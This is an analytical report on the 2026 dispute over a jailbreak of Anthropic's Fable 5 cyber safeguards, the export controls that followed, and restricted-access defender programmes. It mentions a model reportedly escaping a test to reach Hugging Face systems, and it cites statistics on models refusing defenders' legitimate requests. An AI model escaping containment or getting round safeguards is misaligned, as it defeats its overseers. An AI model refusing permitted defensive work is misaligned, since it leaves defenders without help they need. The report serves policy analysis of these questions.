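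Export controls were also a poor fit for the problem. A jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal and a foreign one, but the licence requirement applied only to foreigners. That requirement would have cut off security staff at a British hospital. Anthropic says it already blocked access from inside China. The order stopped American attackers from using Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not separate them from everyone else.

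### The government's case

David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser and now co-chair of the president's science council, gave the fullest public account. He said a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak in the safeguards that separated Fable 5 from Mythos's full hacking abilities. He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass giving access to a cyberweapon was serious by definition, and that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as one (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026).

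Other officials were harsher, and one accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A White House official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of pleading, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

The news site Semafor reported a further motive for the order, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. If the suspicion was correct, it would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5. The Amazon report does not explain this well, because someone who already has Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, has little use for a way round Fable 5's.

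### Anthropic's case

Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything. People close to the company said officials gave no details in their first call and that senior staff had been in touch throughout. The two accounts contradict each other on the refusal, and neither side has published a record of the calls. Both sides agree that officials wanted the model taken down and that Anthropic kept it running until the letter arrived.

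In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published on the day of the order, Anthropic argued mainly that the jailbreak was narrow and that the vulnerabilities were minor, simple and already known. It said that other public models could find them without any bypass. It also argued that if the government withdrew models for flaws of this kind, no developer could release a new model. The company nonetheless supported a legal power to block unsafe releases, provided the process was transparent and based on technical facts.

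In February, President Trump had already told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought limits on their use in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Sacks said the June order had nothing to do with this earlier dispute. Some commentators did not believe him, while others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was.

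### Could other models do the same?

After the order, Anthropic tested whether other models could reproduce the Amazon findings. It reported that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. All eight models that Anthropic named could produce the same demonstration, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5.

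Anthropic had an interest in the result of this comparison. It chose the models, ran the tests and wrote the summary while it wanted its product back on sale and was preparing to list its shares. It gave no success rates or numbers of attempts, so outsiders can't tell whether the weaker models succeeded every time or once in many tries.

The best outside check comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report. She concluded that the behaviour was ordinary defensive work and that other capable models could do it too. But she was not neutral, because Anthropic gave her the report and she signed an open letter against the order.

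Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised that letter, which nearly 150 security leaders signed. He had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute and said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The number of signatories is weaker evidence than it looks, because Moussouris says her colleagues had not read the report. They were supporting the general view that defenders need such tools, and few could have checked what Amazon found.

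An opinion from CAISI would be stronger evidence, since CAISI tests many developers' models and belongs to the department that issued the order. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The only public account of that judgement is Anthropic's, and it does not confirm that other models could reproduce the Amazon findings.

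Anthropic's claim about the reported behaviour is probably true, because three sources with different access to the facts agree on it and no one has published contrary evidence.

### What the comparison says about marginal risk

If eight other models could do what Fable 5 did in the Amazon report, that behaviour added almost no risk, because an attacker would have had no reason to jailbreak Fable 5 for help that was available from weaker models without a jailbreak.

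The comparison does not show how much harm attackers could do with Mythos 5's full ability. When even Haiku 4.5 can do a task, the task is too easy to distinguish a strong model from a weak one. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. The earlier Mythos Preview's large lead over GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench supports that claim.

An administration official told Axios that the government treated Anthropic differently because other companies' models had not reached Mythos's level, so it did not consider them national security threats. Anthropic's comparison and the official's can both be correct, because Anthropic was comparing what Fable 5 had done in the report, while the official was comparing what the underlying models could do without safeguards.

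The government's worry therefore depends on how likely Fable 5's safeguards were to fail broadly. To use invented figures, suppose a broad failure would let attackers carry out 20 more successful attacks a month than they could with other models. If the chance of such a failure in any month is 2%, Fable 5 adds an expected 0.4 successful attacks a month. If the Amazon report is a sign that the safeguards are weaker than people thought, and the chance is really 10%, the expected number rises to two. Tests of the reported behaviour on GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7 do not change either estimate.

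The evidence on that chance is mixed. Before release, the US government, the UK's AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had also set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and argues that the Amazon technique got into the margin but did not reach the dangerous requests beyond it. However, no system in AISI's earlier tests had withstood such attacks, and Anthropic expects someone to find a universal jailbreak for its models eventually.

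This is a serious argument for caution, but it does not explain the timing of the order well. A broad failure was possible on 9 June, when officials let the release go ahead, and still possible on 1 July, when Fable 5 returned with the same underlying model and a classifier aimed mainly at one technique. The government may have become more confident after testing the safeguards for two weeks. If so, a short pause to investigate was defensible, although the reported finding was a poor reason for it.

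### Could anyone have seen an effect on attacks?

Nobody has published a count of attacks that the order prevented, and it would have been very hard to produce one.

Fable 5 had been public for only three days, which gave attackers little time to build it into their work. An attack may take weeks to prepare, and the victim may not discover it until months later, so an attack in June may not appear in June's figures. There was also no visible surge in attacks that the order could have reversed.

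Even a fairly large effect would have been indistinguishable from ordinary variation. Britain's NCSC linked hostile states to 200 attacks on critical infrastructure in the first five months of 2026, or about 24 every 18 days. If attacks occur independently, the count for an 18-day period would usually vary between 14 and 34 by chance alone. The order would have had to prevent about 40% of these attacks for the drop to stand out from this variation, and state hackers are among the attackers least dependent on any one model.

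There was no comparison group either, because Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 everywhere at the same time. Access to other developers' models also changed in those weeks. On 26 June another developer said that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later, Lee (2026) reported in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was waiting for government approval. By then the restriction had spread beyond one company, at least for the newest models, but GPT-5.5 and other older models remained available as substitutes.

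Anthropic's records could be more informative than national statistics. The company keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, so it could have counted the accounts that sought hacking help between 9 and 12 June and checked how many continued on Opus 4.8. That would measure switching between Anthropic's models, but not to competitors' models. Anthropic's 30 June announcement doesn't include these figures.

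The lack of a visible fall in attacks is therefore no evidence that the order failed, and two weeks with few attacks would not show that it worked either.

### The new classifier

Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. This figure covers only that technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block new ones.

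Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without weakening the model for defenders. Anthropic did block it, but she was right that this would make the model less useful to them. The classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more, so outsiders cannot weigh the benefit against this drawback.

When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities and reproduce the exploit demonstration, so someone using the reported technique now gets similar help unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervene. The fix is more useful if the technique could also have drawn out abilities that only Fable 5 has.

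Anthropic later said it wanted Fable 5's classifiers to block clearly malicious work, such as making ransomware, and work that is legitimate only with permission, such as breaking into a network to test it. It did not want Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss, but saw a benefit in the model finding those that many of them could also find. The intended limit will therefore loosen as other developers' models improve.

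By September Anthropic had relaxed this rule, and let all users of Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Officials and Anthropic had no agreed way to decide whether the Amazon finding was serious. Anthropic therefore proposed a severity scale, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Each jailbreak gets a score on four measures:

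| Measure | Question | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | It speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it help with? | The same technique works on many targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack? | It works at once, with little skill |
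| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain it? | It is already public |

The total determines a level from 0 ("Informational") to 4 ("Critical"), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a 0, however easy or widespread it is.

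"Existing tools" include other companies' public models, so the scale's baseline already includes AI. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have scored highly if it had led a model to find the flaw before anyone else could, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell.

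By this standard, the Amazon finding would probably also score zero, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is correct. Anthropic therefore proposed a scale whose most important measure supports its own side of the dispute, which is a reason to have someone else do the scoring. But the measure is sensible because it assesses what a jailbreak would change for an attacker, which officials and Anthropic needed to settle on 12 June.

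The scale is less suited to tracking total danger. A jailbreak that unlocked Mythos 5's skill at attacking networks would have scored high on capability gain in June. By December, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed about as well on AISI's new ranges. The same jailbreak would then score lower because more attackers already had the skill, even though that made the world more dangerous.

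Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares the proposal to CVSS, the system security staff use to rate software vulnerabilities. CVSS is useful largely because the whole industry shares it. Anthropic published its scale in July as an early draft, and no agreed industry version seems to have followed by December. Anthropic appears to use the scale's terms, since it was still describing jailbreaks by severity in September.

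### Testing before release

Anthropic also promised the government more access. It would give selected officials any model that advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with its safeguards, early enough to test both before a broad release. The company would report significant jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry-wide standard.

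More testing might not have prevented the June dispute. The government had already helped test Fable 5's safeguards, and a source close to Anthropic told Axios that officials had not objected to the release. But officials had no rule for deciding when a jailbreak found after release was serious enough to justify withdrawing a model.

By September early US testing had become the administration's stated policy for every new frontier model.

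### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed an order on AI security ten days before the restrictions. Sources told Fox Business that officials had warned Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the order's first test case.

The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects government systems, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and to help the government choose those partners. The order also set a 30-day deadline for creating a clearinghouse to coordinate finding vulnerabilities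 and distributing patches.

Although the order ruled out compulsory licences, the Commerce Department used its separate powers over exports to require one for two models on 12 June. This did not legally contradict the order, but it showed developers that the government could act if they did not cooperate. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the June restrictions turned a voluntary system into a licensing system in practice. The delay to GPT-5.6 supports this view, although OpenAI was legally free to release it.

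*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reviewed it on 4 August, but the White House had no plans to release it publicly, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

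The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. There are also no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The Federation proposes that government-funded independent research centres check the assessments. Such checks would also have helped in June, when the only detailed comparison with other models came from the company whose models were restricted.

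According to people briefed on the framework, cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either condition, and excludes open-weight models. Under one clause, it also cannot be read as restricting open models after release. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), one policy adviser said the framework was never going to be the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3, because it depends on companies wanting the US government's goodwill. Kimi K3.1 Pro is therefore outside the system the government built to deal with models like Mythos 5.

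## Does holding a model back give defenders useful time?

The June order cut defenders off from Mythos 5 along with everyone else. In a restricted release, the developer instead gives a model to defenders first and keeps it from the public for as long as it can. Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes for vetted defenders, and their results show how much defenders repair when they get a head start.

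### The case for a head start

The best argument for holding back a leading model is that it gives defenders time to fix software before rivals catch up. If rivals need six months, defenders who have the model can use that time to find flaws in widely used software, repair them and install the repairs. An attacker who later gets an equal model will then find fewer flaws to exploit. For this to work, the restriction has to last longer than the repairs take.

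The AI Security Institute makes this argument about open-weight models. It calls their lag behind the best closed models a "preparation time" for defenders who can use the closed models. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the company's restricted release in similar terms.

The argument assumes that the attacker's model would have found the same flaws. A little evidence supports this. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, an analysis for the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) counted 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. Independent searchers sometimes find the same flaw, but 18 cases are too few to show how often.

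Delay may also help even if nobody patches anything. Jaya Baloo, security chief at the company Aisle, opposes these restrictions but sets out the case for them in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*. The worry is that a capable model puts years of expertise within reach of people who lack it, unlike state hackers, who already have it. Baloo accepts that access controls can slow the spread of these skills and raise attackers' costs, even if they don't stop the most determined groups.

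### Who gets in, and on what terms

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with about 50 organisations. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and the other members build or maintain critical software. Anthropic paid for most early use with credits. After that, members pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

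On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

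OpenAI relaxed GPT-5.5's safeguards for vetted defenders through Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. Ordinary users get the standard safeguards. Verified defenders get fewer refusals when they analyse malicious software or check that a patch works. A smaller group that protects critical infrastructure can use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which also helps with authorised break-in tests. OpenAI trained this version mainly to refuse less, so it did not expect the model to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

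OpenAI's vetted users had no head start in raw capability because GPT-5.5 had already been public for two weeks. Their advantage over an attacker with an ordinary account lasted only as long as the model's safeguards held. Glasswing members, however, had a model that the public could not use until Anthropic released Fable 5 in June.

The two companies' programmes have since become more alike. The table shows the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and OpenAI's help pages as of autumn 2026.

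| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Programme | Cyber Verification Program | Daybreak Trusted Access |
| Individuals can apply for | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue |
| Organisations can also apply for | Red Team Access, Specialized Access | Daybreak Red |
| Extra conditions at the top | In-depth review with the US government | Separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

All three Anthropic tiers include Mythos 5.1, and Glasswing members are moving to Specialized Access. OpenAI relaxes the safeguards on its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, only for organisations with Daybreak Red. Anthropic may turn down applicants whose identity it can't confirm, whose main business isn't defence, or whose government could force them to hand over access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

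### Found, patched, installed

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has published some of the most detailed results. Its April release, Firefox 150, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) lists 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code.

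Mythos Preview found roughly 73% of those 423 bugs, by Mozilla's breakdown. The rest came from outside reports, other AI models and older methods. An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6, a public model, had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. The jump from 22 fixes to 271 overstates what the new model added, because Mozilla had also built much better software for directing the search and filtering out false reports. An attacker usually has to chain several bugs together to take over Firefox, so not every bug is a way into someone's computer on its own.

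Organisations can also repair their own systems quickly. For AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, staff spent two weeks using several models to attack a copy of the institute's research platform that held no real data. One model found a five-step chain that let an ordinary user reach other people's data, and AISI fixed the flaw. Finding the chain cost less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project cost less than £1,000.

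Staff time was the larger cost. When AISI asked a model only to read the source code, the model produced the most reports of serious flaws but also the most noise, and AISI's most experienced engineers had to sort through the reports. Agents that tested attacks on the running system gave more reliable results. All the models found something worth fixing, so defenders without access to the most restricted model could still have made useful repairs.

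Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and repairs there have been far slower. Anthropic has used Mythos Preview and other Claude models to search this software since before Glasswing began. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals on its public dashboard:

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models reported a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
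| The firms confirmed it was real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic or the firms told the maintainers | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a patch | 629 |
| Users installed the patch | Not known |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. More than half of the reports were sent without an outside check, so some are probably false alarms. The dashboard showed 421 patches in late August, which implies about three more a day since then. At that rate, maintainers would take four years to clear the remaining 4,458 reports. The true rate may be higher, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many of the reports are recent.

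Garrity found reasons to doubt some of Anthropic's figures. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers called only 51.3% that. The dashboard also showed 421 patches, but Anthropic's detailed ledger showed 202. Garrity took the ledger's 245 withdrawn findings as a sign of false alarms, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company also withdraws entries that duplicate known flaws or need their details changed. In November the company lowered three of its totals after finding many duplicates, so Garrity was right that the records needed more checking.

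A shortage of people explains much of the delay. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, says some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly so they could keep up. By contrast, companies using a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They could move faster largely because they were fixing their own code.

OpenAI's programme for open-source software, Patch the Planet, tries to ease the shortage by sending engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits. In the first week they filed 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). Trail of Bits now lists 2,055 issues, and maintainers have accepted patches for 472 of them (23%), nearly twice Anthropic's share. But the projects had applied for or agreed to this help, and the count may include less serious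 bugs, so the comparison only suggests that sending a fix works better than just reporting the bug.

### A simple timeline

A head start protects a particular machine only if the whole chain of work finishes before attackers have an equal model. The time to spare is:

time to spare = L − (f + v + p + d)

L is the lead, counted from the day defenders get the model. The work consists of finding the flaw (f), verifying and reporting it (v), writing the patch (p), and distributing and installing it (d). The table applies this to leads of four months (120 days) and seven months (210 days). The figures are invented, except for the two weeks to patch a browser, which matches the average Anthropic gave in May for serious flaws. That average is probably too short, because it can include only flaws already patched.

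| Days | Browser that updates itself | Volunteer-run library used in other products | Old industrial controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Verify and report | 5 | 45 | 30 |
| Write the patch | 14 | 60 | 90 |
| Install | 14 | 60 | 365 |
| Total | 63 | 195 | 515 |
| To spare with a 120-day lead | 57 | −75 | −395 |
| To spare with a 210-day lead | 147 | 15 | −305 |

The browser is safe with either lead, but the library is safe only with the longer one. No plausible lead is long enough for the controller, because its owner may have to test a patch for months and may be able to install it only during a yearly shutdown. In CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026), Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology write that critical infrastructure relies on fragile, understaffed systems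 that have to run continuously, and that installing patches there without causing problems is harder than writing them.

The owner can still use the time in other ways, for instance by disconnecting the controller from the internet or requiring a second proof of identity at login. These measures work against flaws nobody has found yet.

A head start can even expose machines like this controller to attack sooner. In the example, the patch comes out on day 150 and the lead is 210 days. Attackers who studied the patch would learn of the flaw 60 days before they had a model that could find it for them, and before the shutdown in which the controller could be patched. Publishers therefore often delay releasing the details of a flaw. Anthropic's policy is to wait about 45 days after a patch, which is long enough for most browsers to be updated but not for a controller.

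#### How long was the lead in 2026?

Anthropic announced Glasswing on 7 April, although many partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on AISI's new ranges, were available by 5 November. The lead was about seven months (212 days) from the announcement, and the early users had several weeks more. This estimate assumes that Kimi K3.1 Pro is as good at finding flaws in source code as it is at attacking networks, which AISI's comparison did not cover.

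Admitting defenders two months sooner can matter as much as keeping attackers out for two months longer. Organisations that joined on 2 June had only 156 days. Work on the library in the table would have finished 17 days early if it had started on 7 April, but 39 days late if it had started on 2 June.

A second public model of similar ability can shorten the lead much more. GPT-5.5 appeared about 16 days after Glasswing began and soon matched Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. A member that got Mythos Preview at the launch would then have had a lead of about 16 days, and even the browser's repairs would have been 47 days late. This worst case applies only to attackers who could get past GPT-5.5's safeguards, and only to work that GPT-5.5 did as well as Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was still far behind at writing exploits, so Glasswing members kept most of their lead over attackers who needed that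 skill.

The release of GPT-5.5 also gave thousands of defenders outside Glasswing a strong model, so they could start their own repairs months sooner than if OpenAI had held it back. Releasing a second model publicly therefore shortens the head start of defenders in a restricted programme, but helps those outside it.

### What restriction costs defenders

Most defenders are outside these programmes. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools, yet it had admitted only about 200 by June. Baloo argues that small companies and public bodies lose the most, because AI could make up for the security staff they can't afford, while large organisations have people and money to rely on.

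A small firm doesn't need access to the model to benefit from the flaws it finds in shared software, since the firm runs the same browsers and operating systems as everyone else. That benefit doesn't extend to a firm's own mistakes, such as the misconfiguration AISI found in its cloud platform or the forgotten passwords that attackers used in this autumn's incidents. Someone has to examine the firm's own systems to find those.

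In August, Anthropic began letting Enterprise customers use Mythos 5 to scan their code and suggest patches, but they can't give the model their own instructions. Anthropic argues that this carries much less risk than direct access. It also set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. The credits pay for computing, but maintainers are shortest on time to review reports. Baloo notes that the maintainer of curl announced a month off from reviewing them.

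#### Power in a few hands

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A company with access can protect itself sooner than a competitor without it, and Anthropic, a private firm, decides who gets access. Since October the US government has also helped review every new applicant for Anthropic's highest tier, so a foreign water company may need its goodwill to use the best defensive tools.

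Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might be the best place for this work in the medium term. That would answer part of the objection, but in the autumn both companies still decided for themselves whom to admit.

#### Leaks

Unauthorized people can gain access to a restricted model. According to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from what it knew of Anthropic's past practices (Fortune, 2026). They reportedly used the model regularly, though not for attacks, and still had access two weeks later.

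Each new member makes a leak more likely. If every organisation had an independent 0.5% chance of leaking access in a given month, the chance of at least one leak that month would be 22% with 50 members and 63% with 200. Letting in more defenders is the obvious answer to complaints about exclusion, but it weakens the restriction. Leaked access is still less serious than stolen weights, because the developer can shut off access once it notices the leak.

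#### Refusals

Safeguards also hinder defenders who use the public models. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, studied conversations in which only defenders asked for help. The models refused outright 12.2% of the time. They refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, but none about reading logs, which rarely involves words that sound like an attack.

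A model's refusal to help defenders matters most during an emergency. In July an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and reached systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to CyberExperts' summary of an article by the security firm Cisco Talos, Hugging Face's usual cloud model reportedly refused to help investigate, so staff switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2. Cisco Talos calls this drawback the "safety penalty" and advises organisations to track how often models refuse their requests.

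Trusted-access programmes exist partly to solve this problem, and they probably do for organisations that apply in advance. Anthropic aims to answer applications within seven business days, which is too slow for anyone who discovers during an attack that they need access. The Hugging Face case also supports Baloo's view that open-weight models help both sides, since nobody can cut off attackers or defenders from them.

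### Where commentators stand

Few people in this debate expect a restriction on one model to work for long. In June the security researcher Bruce Schneier told WIRED, in *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*, that smaller and cheaper open models could already match Mythos and Fable with more sophisticated prompting. That claim was too strong for at least one skill, writing full exploits, because Kimi K3 achieved none on ExploitBench a month later. Schneier's forecast that other models would catch up within months, and open ones slightly later, was more accurate.

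Tarah Wheeler, security chief at the consultancy TPO Group, called it "myopic in the extreme" to think that no competitor would develop similar abilities. Wheeler suspected that some already had them and were holding them back to see how the government treated Anthropic. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for such dangers, said in April that the world should prepare for these abilities to be widely available in six to 24 months. Graham saw this as a reason to give defenders the model early.

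The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a few months justify the drawbacks. Chris Wysopal, a founder of the security firm Veracode, asks whether a restriction meaningfully reduces risk or mainly slows the people trying to make systems safer. Baloo thinks it mainly slows them, and compares the present rules to the 1990s export controls on encryption. Ji and Lohn call access controls a temporary solution at best and want the government to lead a long-term defence strategy, because AI companies have little reason to protect the whole country.

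Schneier also doubts that Glasswing has achieved much. In a June blog post, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to trust figures they couldn't check. Anthropic has good reason to keep the details of unpatched flaws secret, and it had been publishing coded records of many findings since April. Outsiders can use these records to check that Anthropic hasn't altered the findings, but only after it releases the details. The complaint about patches still holds for open-source software other than Firefox.

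*We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos as the first model of its kind. Its main objection is that restricting access concentrates power and diverts money and attention from making systems resilient. That does not fairly describe Glasswing, which came with money for finding and fixing flaws. It fits the US government better. While officials were tightening control over AI models, the administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the agency that helps protect the country's critical infrastructure.
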